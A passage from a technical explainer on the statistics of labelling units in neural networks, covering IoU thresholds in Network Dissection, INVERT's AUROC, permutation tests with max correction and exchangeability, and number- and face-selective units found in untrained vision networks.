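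They also checked 49 units that earlier work had labelled "bus" with the 0.04 threshold, using 100,000 ImageNet pictures, of which 300 showed buses. The seven units in VGG-16, in order of IoU from 0.15 down to 0.04, had 45, 53, 24, 19, 12, 12 and 8 buses among their top 100 images. A random 100 images would contain 0.3 on average, so even the weakest unit is far above chance, and the counts mostly fall as IoU falls.

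The results for a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet were much less orderly. Among its 25 "bus" units, the one with the highest IoU (0.11) had no buses in its top 100 images, and neither did seven others. A unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. All 49 units were more active on average for buses than for other images, so each was associated with buses, but the IoU was a bad guide to how strongly. The test is a little harsh because ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm.

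### The threshold on chest X-rays

In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) applied Network Dissection to networks that diagnose lung disease, with 14 labels for diseases, parts of the lung and medical apparatus. They kept both thresholds. They left 0.04 unchanged because they wanted to compare the number of detectors between models, for example a trained model and its initial state, and did not need the number itself to mean much. In one such comparison, giving rare diseases more weight during training raised the count from 65 to 100.

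The stability argument applies here too, but to a different score. Khakzar and colleagues add up the overlap only over images that contain the label, so activity in other images does not lower the unit's score. This matters a great deal for X-rays, which all show the same part of the body in roughly the same position. If a disease tends to appear at the bottom of the left lung, a unit that is active there in every patient, healthy or ill, can score as well for that disease as a unit that responds to the disease itself.

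The chance level and the ceiling change as well. If a diseased area covers 10% of the pixels in the X-rays that show it, a unit active on 0.5% of the pixels in those X-rays can't score above 0.05. So the stability that Bau and colleagues found for photographs needs checking again for X-rays. An increase in detectors over the initial model also shows only the effect of further training, because the networks that Khakzar and colleagues followed had already been trained on ImageNet or on other chest X-rays.

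### Fitting the activation threshold to each label

Much of the trouble with large labels comes from fixing q at 0.005. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied networks that generate pictures of rooms and buildings. For each pair of unit and label, they chose the activation threshold that maximized I/H on a separate set of images, instead of using a fixed q. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the unit is active reveals about whether the label is present. H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the two together. The ratio is 0 if the unit's activity and the label's presence are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

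A unit can now match a label that covers 20% of the pixels by being active on 20% of them, so the ceiling no longer applies. The best IoU scores are correspondingly higher, such as 0.34 for dining tables and 0.29 for sofas.

But the chance level also rises, because q is no longer small. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a class if the IoU exceeded 0.05 and the pixel accuracy exceeded 0.75. Consider a label that covers 20% of the pixels and an unrelated unit that is active on 7%. Their chance IoU is 0.055. They also agree on 76% of the pixels, mostly because both are absent. If pixel accuracy means this share, the pair passes both cut-offs. No threshold is informative for an unrelated unit, so the procedure could choose one that makes the unit active on 7% of the pixels as easily as any other.

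A check against human judgement gives good evidence that the names are sensible for units people can interpret. For 201 of the 512 units in one layer, at least half of people's descriptions used the same word. Of these units, 154 also had an automatic label with an IoU above 0.05, and raters accepted 149 of those labels. But the check left out the 311 units for which people found no common word, and any false detectors are more likely to be among those.

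In the same check, people labelled one unit "sofa" after looking at the 20 images that activated it most. Its automatic label was "ceiling", because much of its activity across 1,000 images fell on ceilings. Neither label is obviously wrong, since they describe different ranges of the unit's activity.

### Doing without an activation threshold

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, worried that the small IoU scores of Network Dissection might be random. Their method, INVERT, usually averages a unit's activation over the image and computes the AUROC for each label, so it doesn't need an activation threshold or pixel masks. The AUROC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann-Whitney test, which tests whether one group tends to have higher values than another, so each match gets a p-value. They use a significance level of 0.05.

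A unit unrelated to any of the labels can easily pass INVERT's 0.05 significance level. Bykov and colleagues searched 50,000 ImageNet pictures with 1,473 labels, made up of 1,000 classes of 50 pictures each and 473 broader labels. For a class of 50, the AUROC of an unrelated unit has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a score of 0.58 is already significant. INVERT reports the label with the best score, which for an unrelated unit would typically be about 0.63. The matches that Bykov and colleagues show often score well above this, up to 0.96, so chance is not a serious explanation for them. The high AUROCs are the reason to rule out chance, and the 0.05 level adds very little.

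They also tested INVERT on output units, whose correct label is known. It named 73–87% of them correctly in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19–20% for Network Dissection. In two networks that mark objects pixel by pixel, the methods were nearly equal, at 95–99%. The gap in the classifiers may arise partly because their output units give one number per image instead of a map, so there is no region to overlap with a mask.

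INVERT tends to choose narrow labels. A single ImageNet class usually had the highest AUROC, so Bykov and colleagues let the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. One unit in ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.96 for "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images. With a higher minimum, the unit was given a broad label for motor vehicles and public transport other than cars, which covers 1.6% of the images, and the AUROC fell to 0.82. The AUROC doesn't show which label is better.

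### Which scores can tell a label from half of it?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this bias in 2025. They took the correct label for a unit, removed it from a random half of the inputs that had it, and checked whether the score fell. In a second test, they added the label to random inputs until twice as many had it. A scoring method passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the units in both tests.

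An AUROC of the kind INVERT uses fell for only 53% of real units in the first test. To see why, suppose a unit is active on exactly the 0.1% of inputs that have a rare label. If half of the labels are removed, 0.05% of the inputs are wrongly counted as unlabelled. These are such a small share of all the unlabelled inputs that the AUROC drops only from 1 to 0.99975, while the IoU drops from 1 to 0.5.

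Five of the 18 scores tested passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). On units with a known function, correlation was best at scoring correct labels above wrong ones. The scores that reduce activations to yes or no did somewhat worse, and Oikarinen and colleagues suspect this is because no single activation threshold suits all units.

So the IoU is a sound way to rank labels, at least compared with the alternatives, but these tests provide no evidence about cut-offs. The correct label can have the highest score for every unit even when no single cut-off separates good matches from bad ones across labels of different sizes.

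Detection Accuracy, the share-of-images measure that Makinwa and colleagues used to compare single labels with formulas, is biased towards large labels because a single overlapping pixel counts as a hit. A unit's activation is likely to overlap a label like "sky" that fills half the picture. In the measure's favour, they found that it was related to the network's performance. For each unit in ResNet-18, they measured the network's accuracy on images in which the unit was active and the labelled thing was present. Across units, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with the label's Detection Accuracy and 0.04 with its IoU.

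It worked less well for choosing labels than for judging them. When they used it to pick the best formula for each unit from the candidates with the highest IoU, 438 of the 512 units received a single label. Its correlation with the network's accuracy, over all images where the unit was active or the described thing was present, fell from 0.33 to 0.22.

### Cut-offs for rarely active latents

Most of the failures Oikarinen and colleagues found occur when units are active on a small share of inputs, and SAE latents are designed to be rarely active. An AUROC near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a latent's label is neither too broad nor too narrow.

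Sampling can cause the same problem. To save money, researchers who use a language model to score descriptions often test them on a mixture of highly activating and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs of each kind. When they added wrong labels at random, correlation fell for 99.9% of the units with ordinary sampling, but for only 60% with the mixture. A description that is much too general can therefore get a high score, because half of the test inputs strongly activate the unit.

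Simon and Zou's cut-off for latents of a protein model, an F1 above 0.5, is much stricter than an IoU cut-off of 0.04. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an F1 of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33, while an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08. Under the ordinary definition of F1, a latent can pass Simon and Zou's cut-off only if the number of places where it is active is within a factor of three of the number the label covers. An IoU cut-off of 0.04 allows a factor of 25. The stricter cut-off excludes most weak matches, but without Simon and Zou's adjustment for protein domains it would also exclude latents that accurately mark one small part of a large structure.

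Any fixed cut-off has this difficulty, because the chance level and the highest possible score both depend on how often the unit is active and how common the label is. The alternative is to compute a separate threshold for each pair of unit and label, either by shuffling the labels or, to test a different claim, by using the scores of an untrained network.

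## How does a permutation test work on units and labels?

Shuffling the labels gives each pair of unit and label its own threshold. If a unit has nothing to do with a label, it makes no difference which inputs carry that label, so handing the label to other inputs at random should produce scores much like the real one. A permutation test does this many times:

1. Score every unit against every label.
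2. Put the inputs' label lists in random order, so that each input gets the labels of another, and leave the activations alone.
3. Score every pair again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. For each pair, count the shuffles b that scored at least as high as the real labels, and compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

The activations stay the same throughout, so the network has to process the inputs only once.

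In the IoU example with six animal pictures, the unit is active on exactly the three that show pets. There are 20 ways to place three pet labels on six pictures, and only the real one gives an IoU of 1, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. Even a perfect match on six pictures is only just significant. More shuffles wouldn't lower p, because there are no other arrangements to try.

### Why the formula adds one

If the null hypothesis is true, the real arrangement is equivalent to one more random arrangement. Together with the B random ones, this gives B + 1 scores, and the real score is equally likely to have any rank among them. It ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1), and first or second with probability 2/(B + 1). The p-value is the real score's rank divided by B + 1, so it cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1).

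Many programs leave out the ones and report b/B, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show how this produces false positives in genetics. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those p-values stay at zero after any correction for multiple testing. The AlexNet layer would have about 306 such zeros. The remedy is to add the ones, which the proofs in *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explain as counting the original arrangement as one of the shuffles.

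Random shuffles can also repeat each other or the original, so the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth put the error at about 2% for a p-value of 0.05 when there are 1,000 possible arrangements. The error is negligible with hundreds of images.

### Keeping only the highest score

The Bonferroni threshold for the AlexNet layer is 0.05 / 306,432. For 1/(B + 1) to be that small, B must be at least 6,128,639. Rescoring every pair that many times requires computing 1.9 trillion scores.

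A method that needs much less computation is to keep only the highest score among all the pairs in each shuffle, then compare every real score with this list of maxima. With 999 shuffles, a pair passes at the 5% level if at most 49 of the maxima are as high as its score, since (1 + 49) / 1,000 = 0.05. In a layer of pure noise, the best real score is another draw from the same distribution as the maxima, so the probability that at least one pair passes, called the family-wise error rate, is 5%. The whole test requires computing about 306 million scores.

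*PERMUTOOLS* (Crosse, Foxe and Molholm, 2024) reports that this "max correction" controls the family-wise error rate even when some of the effects are real (strong control), and that it misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni's or Holm's method. It helps when tests are correlated, because two nearly identical units get their high chance scores in the same shuffles. The second unit therefore hardly raises the maximum, and there is no need to guess the effective number of tests. Each shuffle must apply the same new order of inputs to all labels, because shuffling each label separately would break the correlations between labels such as "sky" and "airplane".

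Each shuffle must also repeat the entire search. If the search fits an activation threshold to every label or combines labels into formulas, it must do so again with the shuffled labels. The best score from each shuffle then reflects the advantage of choosing among billions of formulas, without anyone having to count them. For INVERT, the method of Bykov and colleagues, this would mean comparing the winning label's AUROC with the best AUROC among all the labels in each shuffle.

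Using the maximum sets the same threshold for all pairs, which can hide real matches. With 500 inputs, a rarely active latent and a rare label can reach a correlation of 0.27 by luck. A few thousand such pairs would push the threshold above 0.27, and a common label with a correlation of 0.25 would fail even though that score is unlikely to be luck. One solution is to group pairs by how rare the unit and label are, take the maximum within each group, and divide the 5% error rate among the groups.

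### Keeping the v-th highest score

Someone who is compiling an inventory of detectors may not mind a few false ones. Mirman, Landrigan and colleagues (2018), in *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping*, suggest keeping the v-th highest score of each shuffle instead of the highest. In 95% of shuffles, fewer than v results then exceed the threshold. They looked for places in the brain where stroke damage goes with poor speech recognition, using 99 patients and 1,000 shuffles. A single set of shuffles gave all the thresholds:

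| v | Threshold (t-statistic) | Voxels that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45 | 57 |
| 10 | 5.04 | 261 |
| 100 | 4.42 | 1,527 |

The 57 voxels were hard to see on a brain image. At v = 100 the region was clear, and at most about 6.5% of its voxels were likely to be false positives.

Mirman and colleagues also warn against using false discovery rate methods for such data. In the same study, 1,703 voxels passed at a false discovery rate of 1.8%, which implies about 30 false positives, whereas the shuffles indicated more than 100. Both figures can be right when neighbouring voxels are correlated, because false positives then come in clumps. The 30 is an average, while only about one shuffle in 20 reaches 100.

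### What may be exchanged?

A permutation test is valid only if every shuffled arrangement is as likely as the real one under the null hypothesis. Statisticians call inputs with this property exchangeable. Single pixels and tokens rarely have it, because they resemble their neighbours.

Suppose there are 20 documents of 100 tokens each. Ten are legal texts, and the label "legal" applies to every token in them. A unit is active throughout ten documents, seven of them legal, so its correlation with the label is 0.4. If a researcher shuffles the labels of the 2,000 tokens individually, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of 0.022. The real correlation is 18 standard deviations above their average, and no shuffle will reach it. But the data contain only 20 independent observations, because the label and the unit's activity are constant within each document. Of the 184,756 ways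 to choose ten documents as "legal", 16,526 include at least seven of the ten in which the unit is active. Shuffling whole documents therefore gives p = 0.09, which is not significant.

A much weaker resemblance within documents also causes trouble. For documents of m tokens, dependence multiplies the variance of the chance correlation by about

1 + (m − 1) × r(unit) × r(label)

where each r is the correlation between two tokens of the same document, for the unit's activation and for the label. With m = 100, a label that covers whole documents (r = 1) and a unit with r = 0.1, the factor is 10.9. About 31% of such units would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level without being related to the label at all. For a label like "noun", which changes from word to word, r is close to zero and the problem mostly goes away.

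Many neuroscience studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, that track how much reward an animal expects from an action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied a standard test for such neurons to simulated ones whose firing rates drifted at random. The test classified 42% of them as tracking expected reward, whereas independent trials would have given slightly under 10%. It also gave this result for 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats, even though the expected rewards used in the test came from an unrelated simulation.

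Their solution was to exchange whole sessions. A neuron passed only if it matched the expected rewards of its own session better than those of other sessions. In recordings from rats, this reduced the share of accepted neurons from 32% to 3.6%. The test also became less sensitive, and the share of genuine reward neurons it found in simulations fell from 42% to 29%. Neither shuffling trials within blocks of a session nor using longer sessions solved the problem. Likewise, a researcher working with text needs more documents rather than longer ones.

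*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* takes a more favourable view of such neurons but accepts that slow drift in both quantities makes the link hard to demonstrate.

For images, the test should lay the whole label mask of one picture over the activation map of another. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so a unit that is active at the top of every picture will overlap with "sky" more than scattered pixels would. But it will overlap just as well with the sky from other pictures, so it won't pass. A unit that is active at the bottom of the left lung in every chest X-ray, whether or not the patient is ill, would fail for the same reason.

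### Shuffles that hold something fixed

Sometimes a unit matches a label only because both are related to a third variable. A researcher can hold that variable fixed by shuffling the label only among inputs that have the same value of it.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 images show sky and 40 show an airplane, 38 of them against the sky. A unit that responds to sky is active on 160 of the sky images and 40 of the others. These include 30 of the 40 airplane images. An ordinary shuffle spreads the airplane labels over all 1,000 images, and the unit is then active on about 8 of the labelled images, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so 30 looks far above chance. A stratified shuffle moves the labels separately among images with sky and images without. The expected overlap is then 0.8 × 38 + 0.05 × 2 = 30.5, so 30 is no longer above chance.

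Permutation tests on text often need to hold the word itself fixed. A unit that seems to match "finance" may simply respond to the word "bank". Shuffling the "finance" label only among occurrences of "bank" shows whether the unit distinguishes financial banks from river banks. This kind of shuffle fails when the word completely determines the label, as with the amino acids in Simon and Zou's protein model. The labels then stay the same after shuffling, so every shuffled score equals the real one and p is 1.

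Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, used restricted shuffles to test whether pictures of written words from the same category, such as animals or food, produced similar activity in vision networks. Long words look different from short ones, so the researchers shuffled the categories only among words of similar length.

When many variables must be held fixed, the groups become too small to shuffle. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses regression instead, on a network that predicts DNA activity in zebrafish cells. The method predicts both the DNA activity and a cluster of units from the rest of the layer, then tests whether the two sets of errors are correlated. It starts with the whole layer and tests smaller clusters only within those that pass. A single unit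 must pass at a significance level of 0.05 divided by the number of units. The method tests clusters as well as single units because, as with Enkhbayar's knockoffs, a unit can fail because another carries the same information.

### A formula instead of shuffles

Shuffling takes time, and some researchers prefer to derive p-values from a formula. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, January 2026) tried this on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it emergency-department records and compared its N = 2,304 units with C diagnostic codes, such as "transport accidents".

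Their first measure, saliency, starts from the mutual information between each unit and a code. They rank the units by it and compute

tail share = (units with at least as much mutual information) / N

saliency = −log(tail share)

The second measure, selectivity, is the unit's saliency for one code divided by the sum of its saliencies for all C codes. It would be 1 for a unit that responded to a single code. Each measure has its own p-value, the tail share for saliency and (1 − selectivity)^(C − 1) for selectivity. Knauer and Rodner take the smaller one and apply a Bonferroni correction for two tests on each of N × C pairs:

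p = 2NC × min(tail share, (1 − selectivity)^(C − 1)), capped at 1

For each of four prediction tasks, they tested the pair with the best combination of saliency and selectivity. Two of the four passed:

| Task | Code | Saliency | Selectivity | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalization | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
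| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Saliency can't contribute to any of these results. The top unit for a code has a tail share of 1/N, the lowest possible value. The correction turns this into 2NC × 1/N = 2C, which is at least 2, so the cap always sets it to 1. In the last row, the saliency of 7.74 is log(2,304), the maximum, so no other unit had more mutual information with the code, yet p is 1.00. Knauer and Rodner write that significance is "effectively determined by the selectivity" and attribute this to a loss of statistical power from ranking, but the saliency test has no power at all. Without the correction, the tail share still wouldn't measure evidence of an association, because some unit comes first for every code, even in pure noise.

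The selectivity results are doubtful too. For hospitalization, the unit's saliencies add up to 5.80 / 0.62 ≈ 9.4, which leaves 3.6 for all the other codes. The reported p-value fits C = 18, so the other 17 codes average about 0.2, whereas random ranks would give an average of 1. Much of the unit's selectivity therefore comes from its low ranks for the other codes. A unit that carries little information about any diagnosis would rank low for most codes, and a single high rank by chance would then make it look selective. The formula assumes that a unit's ranks for different codes are independent, so it treats a run of low ranks as very improbable. Knauer and Rodner list this assumption among their limitations.

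Three months later, in *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) had switched to a permutation test. They use the mutual information itself as the saliency, apply each shuffle of the patient records to all codes together, and compare each score with the maximum from each shuffle. Fewer than 1% of TabPFN's units were significantly salient and selective. Transport accidents and congenital malformations were no longer among the best pairs, which now included heart failure, cancer and depression. They had also moved to a newer version of TabPFN and dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases, so the test may not be the only reason for the change.

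Some visits may still depend on each other, because the full training set has 353,150 visits by 182,588 patients, and two visits by the same person are likely to share diagnoses. Knauer and colleagues used at most 7,512 of these visits for a task, so few patients may appear more than once, but keeping each patient's visits together when shuffling would be safer.

### Random directions instead of shuffled labels

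In a 2022 proposal, Janik and Sankaran randomize directions instead. A direction is a weighted sum of the units in a layer, and they search for directions that matter for a given class. Their first score for a direction is the share of the class's inputs for which a small step in that direction raises the network's confidence in the class. They draw candidate directions at random, compare each with a fresh set of random reference directions to get a p-value, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg method to the p-values.

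They note that every candidate needs its own references, which takes a lot of computation, and that some directions reach the maximum score, which spoils their p-values. A more basic problem is that the candidates come from the same distribution as the references, so a candidate is just another random direction. Its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the Benjamini-Hochberg method will usually accept nothing, however well the network has learned the class.

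In their experiment, Janik and Sankaran used a different method, the local false discovery rate. It uses all the candidates' scores to estimate how uninteresting directions score, then gives each candidate a probability of being uninteresting. They also replaced the score with one based on how much the effect of a step along the direction varies between inputs. The test network was a toy with 20 hidden units that had learned to divide a square into a small central disc, the area above and the area below. Out of 500 random directions, the method mostly picked vertical ones for the upper and lower areas, which cross the boundary between them. For the disc, it picked many kinds of directions.

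That result is sensible, but "interesting" here means unusual among random directions in the same network, not more closely related to the class than expected by chance.

### Real matches in untrained networks

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between label and input as well as the link between label and unit. After shuffling, "blue" no longer marks blue pixels. Any unit whose activity depends on colour can therefore match the real labels better than the shuffled ones, whether or not the network has been trained.

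In a second test, Gjølbye and colleagues took 1,561 written words, names and invented words and found each one's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network's activity. They compared these with the item's neighbours in models trained on text or speech. The test covers whole layers rather than single units, but the logic is the same. They shuffled words only among words of equal length. An untrained vision network scored higher than all 1,000 shuffles in every comparison.

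The likely reason is spelling. Words such as "torch" and "touch" look alike, and even an untrained network responds similarly to similar pictures. Gjølbye and colleagues found that a word one letter away from another was among its ten nearest neighbours in the untrained network 33% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. Text models also place some similarly spelled words close together. The shuffles held length fixed but not spelling, so the agreement was real but did not come from training.

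To test for an effect of training, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the same p-value formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

The shuffle test and the comparison with an untrained network can lead to different conclusions about a trained network. In DINOv3-B, a small vision network trained on images without captions, 19.4% of a noun's nearest neighbours were in the same category, and the shuffle test gave p = 0.001. The untrained network reached 18.3%, a difference only about as large as each figure's standard error. The largest DINOv3 network reached 30.8%, far above the untrained one, but its p-value was 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles.

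## What do these searches find in untrained vision networks?

The best-known search of an untrained vision network arose from a dispute about counting. Many animals can judge roughly how many things they see without being taught to, and some neurons in monkeys' brains respond most strongly to a particular number. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a convolutional network trained only to name the objects in ImageNet photographs.

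They showed the network pictures of 1 to 30 dots, using 16 different numbers in that range. More dots usually cover more area, so they drew each number in three styles. One style used dots of about the same size, another kept the total dot area and the spacing constant, and the third used mixed shapes spread over an area with a fixed outline. They made seven pictures for each combination of number and style, for a total of 336.

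The last convolutional layer has 768 channels with 7 × 7 positions each. Nasr and colleagues counted every position in every channel as a separate unit, which gave 37,632 units. For each unit they ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which gives p-values for the effect of number, the effect of style, and the interaction between them (whether the effect of number depends on style). They called a unit number-selective if p was below 0.01 for number and above 0.01 for the other two.

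By this rule, 3,601 units (9.6%) were number-selective. About 78% of them responded most to 1, 2, 4 or 6 dots, and their average response fell gradually on either side of the preferred number, as it does for neurons in monkeys. Nasr and colleagues then trained a small extra network to classify whether two pictures had the same number of dots, using only the responses of these units. It was right 81% of the time on new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that a sense of number can arise as a by-product of seeing natural images.

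### The same search without training

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the same network random weights and repeated the search. In this untrained network, 12.8% of the units were number-selective, more than in the trained one. The average response curves of these units also looked like those of monkey neurons.

Zhang and Wu also tested the networks with more pictures. In the trained network, the share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 pictures per combination and to zero with 80. The share in the untrained network fell in the same way. They concluded that the original result came from testing far too few pictures for so many units.

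False positives can't be the explanation, although small samples do matter here. A unit whose activity is unrelated to number or style has a 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 chance of passing the rule, or about 1%. That would be 369 units, a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues found. The true rate may differ somewhat, because the ANOVA assumes normally distributed values and activations often aren't normally distributed. A p-value already accounts for sample size, so about 1% of unrelated units should still pass with 80 pictures per combination, yet Zhang and Wu found none. The number of units doesn't affect the share that passes either, because the ANOVA tests each unit separately.

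A likelier cause of the fall is the other half of the rule. A unit must show no significant effect of style and no significant interaction, and weak effects are easy to miss in a small sample. Suppose a unit responds clearly to number but also slightly to style. Its average activity in the three styles varies with a standard deviation one tenth as large as the spread among pictures of the same number and style. The ANOVA would miss this style effect with the following probabilities:

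| Pictures per combination | Total pictures | Probability of missing the style effect | Selective units in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 84% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 960 | 41% | about 2% |
| 80 | 3,840 | under 0.1% | 0% |

The real share falls faster than the probability in this example. This is unsurprising, because units must also pass the interaction test and many probably have stronger style effects.

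On this explanation, the units found with 336 pictures do respond to number, but their responses also depend on style. That is a problem for Nasr and colleagues, who were looking for units that respond to number in the abstract. Finding no effect of style in a test with seven pictures per combination is only weak evidence that there is none. Zhang and Wu report only how many units met all three conditions, so their figures don't show whether the effect of number itself weakened as they added pictures.

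### Networks that can count

Networks trained to count certainly carry information about number, so they are a useful check on the rule. Zhang and Wu trained one on the dot pictures, and it named the right number for 95.6% of new ones. The rule classed 68.4% of its units as number-selective, and still classed about 60% that way with 100 pictures per combination. Training had rewarded this network for ignoring style, so style had little effect on its units that a larger sample could reveal.

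They then varied dot size by 50% more than in training. The network still gave the right number 64.2% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, but none of its units passed with 100 pictures per combination.

Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), went further in the same direction. They replaced the dots with computer-generated everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, and tested 16,000 pictures. Three sets of pictures, which differed in the objects shown and how their size varied, took the place of the three styles. The networks had the same basic design as before:

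| Training | Number-selective units | Share of 37,632 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 147 | 0.39% |
| Objects and number | 71 | 0.19% |
| Number only | 19 | 0.05% |

The network trained only on objects counted badly but had more number-selective units than the two that had learned to count, which counted well. In all three networks, the share of number-selective units is below the 1% that would pass if the units' responses were unrelated to the pictures. Nearly every unit must therefore respond at least slightly to the kind of picture, and the sample is large enough to detect it.

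Brandes and colleagues conclude that the networks represent number in patterns across many units. That may be right, but their rule rejects any unit with a detectable response to anything else, so the share of units that pass would shrink towards zero as the sample grows. This makes the result poor evidence for their conclusion. A more stable rule would compare effect sizes, for example by requiring that number explain ten times as much of a unit's variation as style does.

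### What the untrained count shows

The 12.8% still undermines the claim that learning to recognise objects produced the number-selective units, because the same search finds at least as many without any learning. Random weights also gave similar response curves, which weakens the comparison with monkeys. Part of that similarity is built in. If the same pictures determine a unit's preferred number and its response curve, the curve has to peak at that number, although it doesn't have to fall off smoothly on both sides.

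But 12.8% is about 13 times the chance rate, so most of these matches are probably unlearned matches rather than chance matches. One plausible source is the total length of the dots' edges. Thirty dots have about 5.5 times as much edge as one dot in the style with constant total area, and 30 times as much in the style with constant dot size. The activity of a unit that responds to edges will therefore vary with number in both styles. It will also differ between the styles, but a small sample can miss this difference.

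Training may still have affected the units, because two networks can have equal shares of selective units but differ in how closely those units' responses follow number. The 12.8% comes from a single set of random weights, so it isn't evidence that training reduces the share.

Nasr and Nieder, two of the original researchers, have since changed the claim. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), they write that number units emerge in networks trained on objects and also in networks "not trained on any task at all". They take this as a sign that the number sense relies on mechanisms inherent to the visual system. On this view, number units can emerge without exposure to natural images, which the 2019 paper had offered as a sufficient cause.

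### Selective units as a model of innate ability

Some neuroscientists hope to find selective units in untrained networks. Newborn animals can estimate number, and monkeys have number neurons before anyone trains them to count, and random wiring might be enough to explain this. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on AlexNet in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained copy, showed it between 1 and 30 dots in three styles, and found units tuned to number. The same group published the full study in 2021 as *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, and their university, KAIST, presents it as evidence that innate abilities can emerge from layered random connections without learning. Cho (2026), in *Multiple Numerical Representations Within Single Units of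 Deep Neural Networks*, cites units in untrained networks that respond to the ratio or the difference between two numbers.

The group's study of faces has the more thorough controls. Evidence from brains is mixed on whether face neurons need visual experience to develop. Monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face areas, but people blind from birth have areas that respond selectively to faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) therefore searched 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights for face-selective units. They used greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position.

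A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to the other pictures at p < 0.001, without correction for multiple tests. As in the work of Nasr and colleagues, each position in a channel counted as a separate unit, so the last convolutional layer had 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units. On average, 250 of them were face-selective, with a standard deviation of 63 between networks. The test was two-sided and only units that preferred faces counted, so at most about 22 would be expected to pass by chance.

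| Layer of untrained AlexNet | Face-selective units |
|---|---|
| First | 0.008% |
| Second | 0.047% |
| Third | 0.491% |
| Fourth | 0.534% |
| Fifth | 0.579% |

The chance rate is at most 0.05%, so the first two layers have no more face-selective units than chance could produce. The third layer is the first to have more than that.

Several checks support the label "face" for these units. They responded more to new faces, including computer-generated ones and pictures from other laboratories, than to other objects, which rules out chance as the main explanation. They responded less to upside-down faces, to scrambled faces, and to "texforms", pictures that keep the texture of a face but destroy its layout. The comparison with scrambled faces may be partly circular, because scrambled faces were one of the six categories in the original picture set. When Baek and colleagues built up each unit's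 ideal picture from light and dark blobs, the result looked roughly like a face.

But untrained networks also have units that prefer other objects. Among the units that Baek and colleagues studied in detail, 772 preferred horns, 465 faces, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands. The artificial ideal pictures also activated the face units more strongly than real faces did, so "face" describes only part of what activates them.

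Training did not simply add to these units. Baek and colleagues trained the network on three versions of ImageNet and counted again:

| Training images | Face-selective units found | Selectivity compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | |
| ImageNet classes without recognisable faces | 2,452 | lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 3,561 | lower |
| ImageNet with added face pictures | 3,585 | higher |

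The network had the most face units before training. Training on images with added faces left fewer face units, but these were more selective, and the network's activity became more useful for telling faces from other objects. After training without faces, the units were less selective and the activity was less useful for this task, as one might expect from the monkeys raised without faces. Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring provides rough selectivity, which experience then sharpens or weakens.

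This is a reasonable hypothesis about brains. The experiment shows that selectivity can exist before any learning, but it doesn't show that infants' face neurons arise this way. AlexNet is built to apply the same filter at every position, which is a strong design constraint, and the real visual system may have inherited wiring that is far from random.

The same data imply that if this test finds a few hundred face-selective units in a standard trained ImageNet classifier, training need not have created any of them. A lower count after training doesn't mean that training was irrelevant, since the remaining units may be much better face detectors.

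### Network Dissection before and during training

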